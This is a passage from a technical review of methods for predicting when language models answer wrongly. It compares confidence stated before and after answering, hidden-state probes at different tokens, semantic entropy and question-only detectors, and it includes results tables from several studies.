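| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
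| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

The score rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, usually by 0.01 to 0.08. Many of these differences are within the noise for a single model, but their direction is consistent. Kale concludes that waiting helps most on maths, but this conclusion depends entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other six models gained an average of about 0.03 on maths, compared with 0.05 on factual questions.

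*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) gives more detail on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its AUROCs match the earlier ones to two decimals, even though the two papers list different datasets, so they are probably the same results and should count only once. Claude's rise on maths, from 0.500 to 0.791, is well outside the 95% intervals. But the experiment limited outputs to 450 tokens, which may have cut some maths solutions short. Unfinished solutions are easy to recognise as failures, which could explain part of the rise.

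Claude's fall on logic is less certain, because the intervals before and after answering overlap. The two papers also report different changes in its calibration error on logic, which falls from 0.34 to 0.27 in one and rises from 0.341 to 0.472 in the other. A decline would have a precedent, though, since the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which long reasoning improved a model's answers but made it worse at judging them.

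The prompts may also account for some of the gap. In Kale's seven-model study, only the early prompt included instructions to consider the number of steps and the ways the model might fail. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can change which of two confidence signals looks better, even when the answers are the same.

*Beyond Calibration* also includes 201 questions in Marathi, an Indian language, about local events. AUROC rose from 0.521 before answering to 0.579 after answering for GPT-5.4, and from 0.558 to 0.616 for Claude. On these questions, confidence before answering predicted correctness at close to chance level, and confidence after answering was only slightly better.

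Rereading a fluent false answer may do little to help a model recognize that it is false. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from the English and Marathi study by type of error. Where the model had invented facts, its average confidence was 0.837 before answering and still 0.758 afterwards. One possible reason is that models attend too little to the answer when they state their confidence. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Seo and colleagues (2025) gave this explanation and linked it to overconfidence.

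### Training a model to state its confidence

A model's stated confidence before answering can be a poor predictor of its accuracy because the model hasn't been trained to give such estimates. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found almost no correlation between their confidence before answering and their accuracy. Fine-tuning substantially improved the estimates for all ten. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models without this training for a yes-or-no prediction instead of a percentage, and also found that overall confidence was a poor guide to overall performance.

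In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence. The model answers a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward that depends on whether the answer is right and how close the stated confidence is to a target. Two of the methods they compared used the share of correct attempts as the target, but one asked for confidence before the reasoning and the other after the answer. These are the results for their 7-billion-parameter model.

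| Questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Brier, before | Brier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (maths) | 0.681 | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| TriviaQA | 0.606 | 0.840 | 0.235 | 0.177 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.384 | 0.278 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.557 | 0.657 | 0.503 | 0.311 |

The gaps in AUROC run from 0.07 to 0.23, much larger than most of Kale's. But each column comes from a separately trained model, with its own answers, and all the training was on maths. The early estimate is also harder to train by this method, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and early confidence barely varies between them. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the early estimate ended up nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.508 on maths, so some of the gap reflects a training failure.

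A confidence estimate made after answering can also do well without learning to check individual answers. Finlay and colleagues trained another model to state its confidence after answering, but used the grade of that answer as the target. This model had a lower AUROC than the one trained on the share of correct attempts in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes and four sets of questions. Working through a problem may show how difficult it is, which may help as much as spotting a mistake in the answer.

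CALIBER has one model state its confidence before and after answering. It trains the early estimate on the share of attempts that are correct, and the late estimate on the grade of the specific answer given. Swapping these targets raised calibration error on all three question sets outside maths, for both model sizes. For the 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, for example, the error rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

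The swap should matter less for the early estimate, because single grades are a noisier version of the same target. But training a late estimate on the share of correct attempts does not directly reward it for distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one.

Finlay and colleagues report accuracy scores only for CALIBER's late estimate, so the accuracy gap between its two estimates can't be calculated either. On the question sets outside maths, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose between the two estimates by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong.

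### When reading the work makes the estimate worse

For coding agents, which are models that program by reading files and running commands, the estimate made before an attempt may even be better than the one made after. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended P(IK) to these agents as P(IS), the probability that the agent succeeds. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to existing software. Before any attempt, an agent read the task, explored the code and estimated the chance of success. After the attempt, an agent built on the same model reviewed the proposed change and gave a new estimate.

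AUROC fell from 0.62 before the answer to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but all three are in the same direction. The predictions made after the answer were also far too confident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they gave an average success rate of 73%, while the actual rate was 35%.

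Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the early agent gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure about a specific setting in the Chromium browser. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the change failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

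## Probes at the end of the question and inside the answer

Comparisons of the confidence a model states before and after answering usually change the prompt as well as the timing. Linear probes avoid this problem because an early and a late probe can use the same model, answers and grades, and differ only in the token they read.

Orgad and colleagues made this comparison with four open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, and an instruction-tuned version of each. They used ten datasets, most with 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The models answered in their own words by greedy decoding, with at most a short instruction, because the researchers wanted answers like the ones users see. The film-review prompts also needed one worked example. An answer counted as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. On one dataset this rule rejected too many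 good answers, so the researchers had a language model grade them instead. They excluded refusals.

They fitted a logistic regression for each token position and chose the layer that did best on validation data, so the early and late probes each used their own best layer by that measure.

### Finding the exact answer

The late probe reads the exact answer token, which first has to be located in the response. For tasks with only a few possible answers, Orgad and colleagues located it with simple rules. For open questions, they searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, as is usually the case when the answer is wrong, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy the short answer from the response. They tried up to five times, checked that the copied text occurred in the response, and dropped the question if no attempt worked.

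An answer often spans several tokens, and the probe did better at the last of them than at the first. This makes sense, because the state at "Frederick" can't reflect whether the next word will be "Forsyth". The probe did about as well at the token just after the answer as at the answer's last token.

A deployed system has no reference answer to search for, so it would need the extraction step for every response. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each model successfully extracted the answers from its own output 95% to 99% of the time. Extraction would therefore require either one more model call per response or a small model trained to do it.

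The search method could also favour the late probe. On open questions, a text match located most of the right answers and a language model located most of the wrong ones. If the two methods tend to stop at slightly different tokens, for example if one includes a title or a full stop, a probe could learn that difference instead of how to detect errors. The trial on 1,000 questions doesn't settle this, because it measured how often extraction succeeded, not how well a probe did afterwards. But this bias is unlikely to explain most of the gap, which is just as large on tasks with a fixed set of answers, where the same rules located both right and wrong answers.

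### The gap on ten tasks

These are the AUROC scores of the two instruction-tuned models on three of the datasets. In Winobias, the model has to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to, and the correct answer sometimes goes against a gender stereotype. Math consists of short word problems.

| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
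|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

At the exact answer, the gap is 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia, 0.10 to 0.13 on Winobias and 0.20 to 0.23 on Math. The next table gives the gap for all ten datasets, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows what the average gap would be if the late probe used the last generated token instead.

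| Task | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average | Average at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Winogrande (common-sense pronoun puzzles) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
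| Winobias | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| HotpotQA, without passages | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Natural Questions, with passages | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Movies (who played this character?) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

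The late probe did better in 39 of the 40 combinations, by 0.11 on average. The gap is smallest where the model has to recall a fact, as in Movies, HotpotQA without passages and TriviaQA, and largest on Math, where it has to work out the answer.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the HotpotQA prompts lowered the early probe's average score from 0.75 to 0.58, but the late probe's only from 0.82 to 0.76. Without passages, an early probe can detect whether the model has learned much about the people and places in the question. Success with passages depends on whether the model finds and combines the right sentences, and it may do much of that while it writes. Passages alone don't always widen the gap between the probes, though, since it was only 0.06 on Natural Questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also found a larger gap on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions.

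Some averages combine very different results from individual models. On film reviews, the early probe scored 0.96 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which left almost no room for improvement. For Llama-3-8B, the early probe scored 0.68 and the late probe scored 0.97.

The early probe scored higher than the late probe only for Mistral-7B on NLI, where it scored 0.88 and the late probe 0.84. Ranking the same answers by the average probability of their exact answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.02, which means that low confidence went almost perfectly with correct answers, when it normally goes with errors. Perhaps the model gave one of the three possible labels with unusual confidence and was nearly always wrong when it did. Because of this odd result, the dataset is weak evidence that reading the answer can make error prediction worse.

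The average gap of 0.11 reflects how much more information a linear probe can extract once the model has written the answer. Randomness in the answers doesn't contribute to it, because each question had a single greedy answer.

### Choosing the wrong token can erase the gap

Over all 40 combinations, the average gap between the last-token probe and the question-only probe is only 0.02, and the question-only probe scores higher in 12. One of those 12 is Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, where the last-token probe scored 0.71 and the question-only probe scored 0.76. Comparing only these two positions in that case would suggest that reading the answer makes prediction worse.

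Moving the probe by a single token can change whether waiting for the answer appears to help. For the base Mistral-7B on Winobias, the scores were 0.78 at the end of the question, 0.65 at the last token, 0.84 at the token before it and 0.89 at the exact answer. The gap between the later score and the end-of-question score is therefore −0.13, 0.06 or 0.11, depending on which of the three later tokens is probed.

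Orgad and colleagues also probed the tokens in between and found a similar pattern in nearly all models and datasets. The signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model starts to write, peaks at the exact answer, falls again, and recovers somewhat towards the end. They interpret the early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question.

The dip plausibly occurs because the words before the answer offer no new evidence while the question's influence on the hidden states fades. For example, the text "The capital of Connecticut is" is the same whether the model goes on to write Hartford or New Haven. At "Hartford", the hidden state combines the question with a specific answer, and the probe may detect how well the two fit. Later states probably help mostly to continue the sentence.

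Researchers can avoid searching for the exact answer in two ways. Wang and colleagues read the end of the first sentence because models often state the answer there, so they only had to find a full stop. For longer solutions, a researcher can tell the model to finish with its answer in a fixed form, so that the last tokens are the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, used such a format for maths problems and read the second-to-last token.

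The choice of token may also explain an early null result. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) trained small neural networks on the internal activations of six now-superseded models with about 7 to 40 billion parameters. Before the first answer token, the networks had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80 on trivia and on questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. Snyder et al. mention in passing that using the final token, or combining all generated tokens, did not meaningfully improve the results.

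But those models kept writing for up to 100 tokens. In one example from the paper, Falcon-7B completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and then describes the city's immigrants and students. The final token of such a response is far from the answer, and an average over all tokens mostly covers text unrelated to the question. Snyder and colleagues did not test the answer token, so their result agrees with the gap of 0.02 that the later study implies for the last token.

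They also ruled out the possibility that the early signal came only from the classifier detecting the first word the model was about to write, since about 96% of the responses began with a line break.

### Late predictors that need no training

P(True) reads the answer, but the question-only probe still scored higher in 38 of the 40 combinations that Orgad and colleagues tested. On Math with Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, the probe scored 0.72 and P(True) 0.48. The two tied in one of the remaining combinations, and both scored close to 0.5 in the other. The probe had learned from thousands of graded answers on the same task and P(True) had not, so for these models training helped more than seeing the answer.

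Token probabilities are a stronger baseline. One simple predictor of errors is the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its exact answer. On TriviaQA with the base Mistral-7B, this predictor scored 0.85, about the same as the late probe's 0.84 and well above the early probe's 0.74. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored only 0.74, slightly below the early probe's 0.76. Waiting for the answer to use token probabilities could therefore improve error prediction a lot for one version of a model and not at all for another.

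### Repeats on other models

Later studies cover more models, but none repeats the full comparison. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) probed seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. They read the hidden state before the first answer token and at the next four positions. The table shows the probes' AUROC at the first and last of these positions, alongside the AUROC of a score based on the average token probability over the full response.

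| Model | Probe, before the answer | Probe, four tokens in | Token probability, full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.752 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the signal was clearly strongest before the answer, while in the larger Pythia-6.9B it was the same at both positions. In Qwen2.5-7B it was also strongest before the answer, but by only 0.03. Roy and colleagues suggest that Qwen's instruction training may explain why the two 7-billion-parameter models differ, but they note that the models also differ in design and training text, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

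These differences may be noise. Each p-value comes from just five folds of the data, with about 100 test questions per fold. The result for Pythia-1.4B does not survive a Holm–Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons, although Roy and colleagues state that it does. The correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and this one is 0.012. The paper also gives two figures for how far token probability beats the best probe in Pythia-6.9B, 0.157 in the text and 0.101 in a table.

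The fourth token of an answer is an arbitrary place to probe, because it may come before, inside or after the exact answer. A drop by that point is consistent with the dip in the earlier profile but is weak evidence about the value of a finished answer. The token-probability scores are more informative here. They beat the question-only probe in all seven models, by 0.09 on average and by 0.16 in Pythia-6.9B, so waiting for the whole answer improves prediction even in the data that suggest an early peak. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because about 400 training questions per fold is very few for a probe. On the same dataset, with far more training questions, the question-only probes of Orgad and colleagues scored 0.73 to 0.77.

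In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) compared probes at the last prompt token with probes at the last answer token in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered questions about a passage in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of the two languages that many people in India use in chat. Singh trained each probe on English or Hindi and tested it on Hinglish.

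| Model | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.898 → 0.924 | 0.953 → 0.963 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.917 → 0.939 | 0.939 → 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.876 → 0.934 | 0.943 → 0.964 |

The late probe scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.06. Singh asked for short, direct answers, so the last token was probably close to the exact answer. The last-token problem should therefore matter less here.

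The scores are hard to interpret. Mistral-7B got at most 22 of the 2,242 Hinglish questions right (under 1%), so a handful of those correct answers could noticeably change its AUROC. An answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference, so a correct answer in the wrong language would have counted as an error. A probe might then do well by detecting which language the model will use, and it may be able to do so before the model answers. On English questions, where the models were right 61% to 86% of the time, the best within-language probes reached an AUROC of only 0.77 to 0.84.

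### A better early probe can beat a simple late one

Mrykhin and Malykh changed the probe rather than the token it reads. Their method inserts a few vectors, usually at the start of the prompt, and trains them together with a linear classifier. The model's weights stay fixed, but the inserted vectors change what its layers compute, which can make it easier to predict from the hidden states whether an answer will be wrong. They tested the method on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, using trivia, school maths and medical exam questions.

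In eight of the nine combinations, the new probe scored higher at the end of the question than an ordinary linear probe did near the end of the answer. The result is more impressive because the new probe used settings chosen for the late position, even at the early one.

The answer may still be useful, because the same method also improved the late predictor, for example from 0.755 to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B on trivia and from 0.704 to 0.783 on maths. A fair comparison would use the new probe at both positions, but Mrykhin and Malykh show its early scores only in a plot. The ordinary late probe is also a weak baseline for trivia, because it reads the second-to-last token rather than the exact answer.

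The result fits the idea of usable information, that a stronger reader can extract more from the same question, so part of the gap between two linear probes comes from their simplicity. But the stronger reader needs much more training, which took about 85 GPU minutes for Qwen3-8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on maths, whereas fitting an ordinary probe to saved states is a small regression. Inserting vectors at the start of the prompt also changes every later state, so the model has to process the question an extra time to write its normal answer.

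### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice prompt contains the answer options, so a model can compare them before it writes anything. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) traced when this happens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using 2,365 four-option school science questions, they trained probes to identify the winning option from hidden states at several points after the options. Probes on the middle layers could already identify it at the line break after the last option, before the model had read the word "Answer".

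They then reassigned the letters at random but kept the option texts in the same order. At the line break, the probes could no longer predict the winning letter, but they could still predict the position of the winning text. Near the point where the model writes its answer, this pattern reversed. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and then look up its letter. The researchers also edited the hidden states directly, and the results supported this account.

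These probes identify which option the model favours, not whether that option is right. But the finding suggests that a question-only error predictor has much more information to use on multiple-choice questions, because the hidden state already reflects a particular answer. It also suggests that the line break after the options may be the best place to read the hidden state. By the last prompt token, a probe can easily read the favoured option's letter but not its text, and the letter alone is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. Wong and colleagues did not test error prediction, so both suggestions are guesses.

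If the answer is a single letter, the gap should be small because a model computes the probabilities of the next token almost linearly from its final-layer state. A linear probe can therefore easily read the letter at the last prompt token, and waiting for the model to write it adds little. The small gap that Ni and colleagues (2025) found on MMLU is consistent with this. In a free-form answer, the next token is usually "The" or a line break, which carries little information about the rest of the answer.

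However, the gap can remain even when the prompt contains the candidates. Winobias and Winogrande name both candidates, and HotpotQA with passages supplies the source text, yet these three tasks had gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. The models answered in sentences on these tasks, so they may have selected a candidate only after they began to write. The gap probably depends more on whether the model has selected an answer by the end of the prompt than on whether the prompt contains the options.

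Lucky guesses also limit both predictors on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model can reliably answer half the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of its right answers are lucky guesses. A predictor that identifies every guess, but can't tell lucky from unlucky, ranks the other four fifths of right answers above all the wrong ones and ties the lucky fifth with the wrong answers. Its AUROC is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$ whether it reads the model's state before or after the answer letter, and it could do better only with information about the correct answers that the model doesn't have.

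If a model guesses on nearly every question, a probe can hardly predict which answers will be wrong. This may explain why Mrykhin and Malykh, testing Qwen3-0.6B on the medical exam questions, got an AUROC of 0.514 from an ordinary probe after the answer and 0.519 from their improved one.

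## Sampling several answers, and predicting their spread from the question

A model that guesses will often give a different answer when asked again. Some error detectors therefore sample several answers to one question and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It falls between the early and late predictors because it needs several finished answers but gives only one score per question, as a question-only predictor does.

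### Semantic entropy in three steps

The first step is to sample ten answers to a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", at a temperature above zero. Suppose seven of them name Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, in varying words.

The second step groups the answers by meaning, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings but the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the answers in pairs, and two answers match if each follows from the other. Each answer joins an existing group if it matches a member, and otherwise starts a new group.

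The third step computes the entropy of the groups' shares, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k = 0.250+0.322+0.230 = 0.80.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

The original version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave to the sampled texts, while a simpler "discrete" version counts answers, as above. The two seem to perform similarly. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports both for Falcon-7B-Instruct on five datasets, and their AUROCs differ by at most 0.013.

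### One score for every answer

All ten answers about Australia get the same score of 0.80, so semantic entropy can't separate the seven right ones from the three wrong ones. The score would also be 0.80 if Sydney were the capital. An even split between two answers has a lower entropy, 0.69, although at most half of the answers are then right.

With answer-level labels, semantic entropy therefore has the same ceiling as a question-only predictor. Given the model's overall chance of answering a question correctly, ten separate samples add no information about whether one further answer is right. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the ceiling was an AUROC of 0.856. Drawing a hundred samples would make the entropy estimate less noisy but would not raise that ceiling. Under greedy decoding the ceiling is 1, as for any question-only predictor.

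The same samples can also be used to score individual answers. Semantic agreement is the share of samples that mean the same as the answer being scored, which is 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Agreement can exceed the question-only ceiling because it depends on which answer the model gave.

Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when a question has many right answers. For example, Kadavath and colleagues saw varied correct programs in their study of answer entropy, and this variety raises the entropy even though none of the programs is wrong.

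### Errors the model repeats every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. For each wrong greedy answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They built separate test sets for self-consistent and varying errors, with equal numbers of errors in each. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

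| Predictor | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained probe, last answer token | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Trained probe, plus a second model's states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples did not vary. The probe's loss of 0.10 is more informative, because it suggests that the hidden states behind a repeated error look more like those behind a right answer, though a probe trained on graded answers can still tell many of them apart.

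Tan and colleagues did not test a question-only probe. A probe trained on correctness could in principle flag some repeated errors, for example by detecting topics on which the model is often wrong. A probe trained to predict entropy would learn to rate these questions as low-risk, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Repeated, or self-consistent, errors may also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. On SciQ, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors tend to differ between models, which is probably why a second model's hidden states help detect them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

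Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found the same problem in newer models. The share of falsely answered questions on which all the samples formed one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets.

The 99% figure probably reflects the grouping method as well as the model. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and two summaries with different figures can have very similar embeddings. When they replaced the fixed groups with a graded measure of similarity, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the summaries rose from 0.492 to 0.750, so the samples did differ in ways that the grouping had discarded.

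### Predicting the spread from one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict semantic entropy without sampling several answers. For each training question, they saved hidden states from a greedy answer and sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that minimised the total squared distance between each value and its group's mean. They trained a logistic probe to predict each question's group.

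Training the probe requires no graded answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe uses a single hidden state, which Kossen and colleagues take from either the last prompt token or the last token of the answer.

They tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, search queries, biomedical questions and questions about Wikipedia passages. For short answers, the late probe predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. The early probe scored slightly lower. Both sets of scores appear only in plots, so the paper gives no exact gap.

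These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts entropy, which is easier than predicting errors. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would detect errors exactly as well as semantic entropy does, and would also miss errors that the model repeats across samples. The biomedical set includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe for Llama-2-7B did well there by recognising the question type.

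On correctness, they report that probes trained on graded answers performed similarly at the two positions when the answers were short. The gap is smaller than the one Orgad and colleagues found at the exact answer token, probably because of the prompt. It contained five examples of brief answers and ended with "Answer:", so the next token was normally the start of the answer. The model therefore had to choose an answer, or at least how it began, by the end of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues probed models that often wrote several other words first.

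In a check on what the probe responds to, the researchers added a helpful passage to trivia questions. The average entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the late probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too, although the probe had never trained on prompts with passages. (Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% in this test. The paper elsewhere gives the same model an accuracy of 64.8% on short trivia answers, so the two experiments probably used different prompts.)

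### Entropy labels transfer better than correctness labels

Entropy labels helped most on new tasks. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested how well it detected errors on the others. For every model, the probe trained on entropy labels beat the one trained on graded answers.

| Model | Gain in AUROC points on new tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 3.5 |
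| Phi-3 Mini | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 and 2.2 | 3.0 and 0.4 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference was only −2.0 to 2.8 points. So correctness labels were about as useful as entropy labels within a dataset and less useful on new datasets. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model. They also suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn cues specific to one dataset, such as which topics the model handles badly.

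These gains come from changing the training labels, so they are little evidence of how much waiting helps. The transfer comparisons for short answers used late probes, so we don't yet know whether an early entropy probe would transfer as well.

On new tasks, semantic entropy and P(True), which both used ten extra sampled answers here, still detected errors better than the entropy probes, which predict the spread of answers without sampling them. The probes came close with roughly a tenth of the compute.

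### A question-only detector that beats sampling

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim in *HALT* that the question alone is enough to detect errors accurately, and that adding the answer improves detection only marginally. Their detector, later renamed DRIFT, runs alongside the model as it writes, so a system can send a risky question elsewhere without delaying the others.

The question-only version is a small transformer network that takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one intermediate layer and outputs the probability that the answer will be right. A second version also uses the answer's tokens. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained both on one graded answer per question and compared them with semantic entropy and with HaloScope, a method that learns from the hidden states of ungraded answers. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B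 and Gemma-3-4B.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | HaloScope | Detector, question only | Detector, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.844 | 0.906 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.778 | 0.723 | 0.820 | 0.859 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.696 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.802 |
| WebQuestions (search queries about entities) | 0.792 | 0.766 | 0.815 | 0.843 |

The version with the answer scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.042 (range 0.009 to 0.069). On trivia the average gap was 0.06, which seems more than marginal and is within the range Orgad and colleagues found for instruction-tuned models.

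Bhatnagar and colleagues also claim the best AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, based on the version of their detector that reads the answer. The question-only version also beat both outside methods in those ten, by 0.007 to 0.074. In the other two, both on MMLU-Pro, HaloScope scored higher than either version. For these models, a trained detector that read only the question usually beat methods that needed one or more answers.

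The outside methods are weak baselines, however, because neither uses graded answers, while the detector had 4 to 30 million parameters and a pool of up to 31,000 graded questions per dataset. Tan and colleagues found that an ordinary late probe with graded training data also beats semantic entropy in nearly all their tests, so a simple probe trained on the same labels as the detector would be a fairer baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much of the detector's success comes from its design.

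Correctness labels transferred better in the same paper than in Kossen and colleagues' work. Its detectors, trained on one dataset and tested on another, mostly had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93. They were trained on far more questions than the 2,000 that Kossen and colleagues used for short answers, which may explain part of the difference. The scores in this test closely match those of the version that sees the answer, so the test probably used that version. The question-only version may transfer less well.

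Bhatnagar and colleagues also took a detector trained on complete answers and tested it on unfinished ones. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was 4.9 points lower when it saw only the first 5% of an answer's tokens than when it saw all of them. For the same model, a detector trained on questions alone was only 3.9 points behind the detector that saw the complete answer. So a detector trained on complete answers was probably no better, when given just the start of one, than a detector trained on questions alone.

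### How low a bar semantic entropy can be

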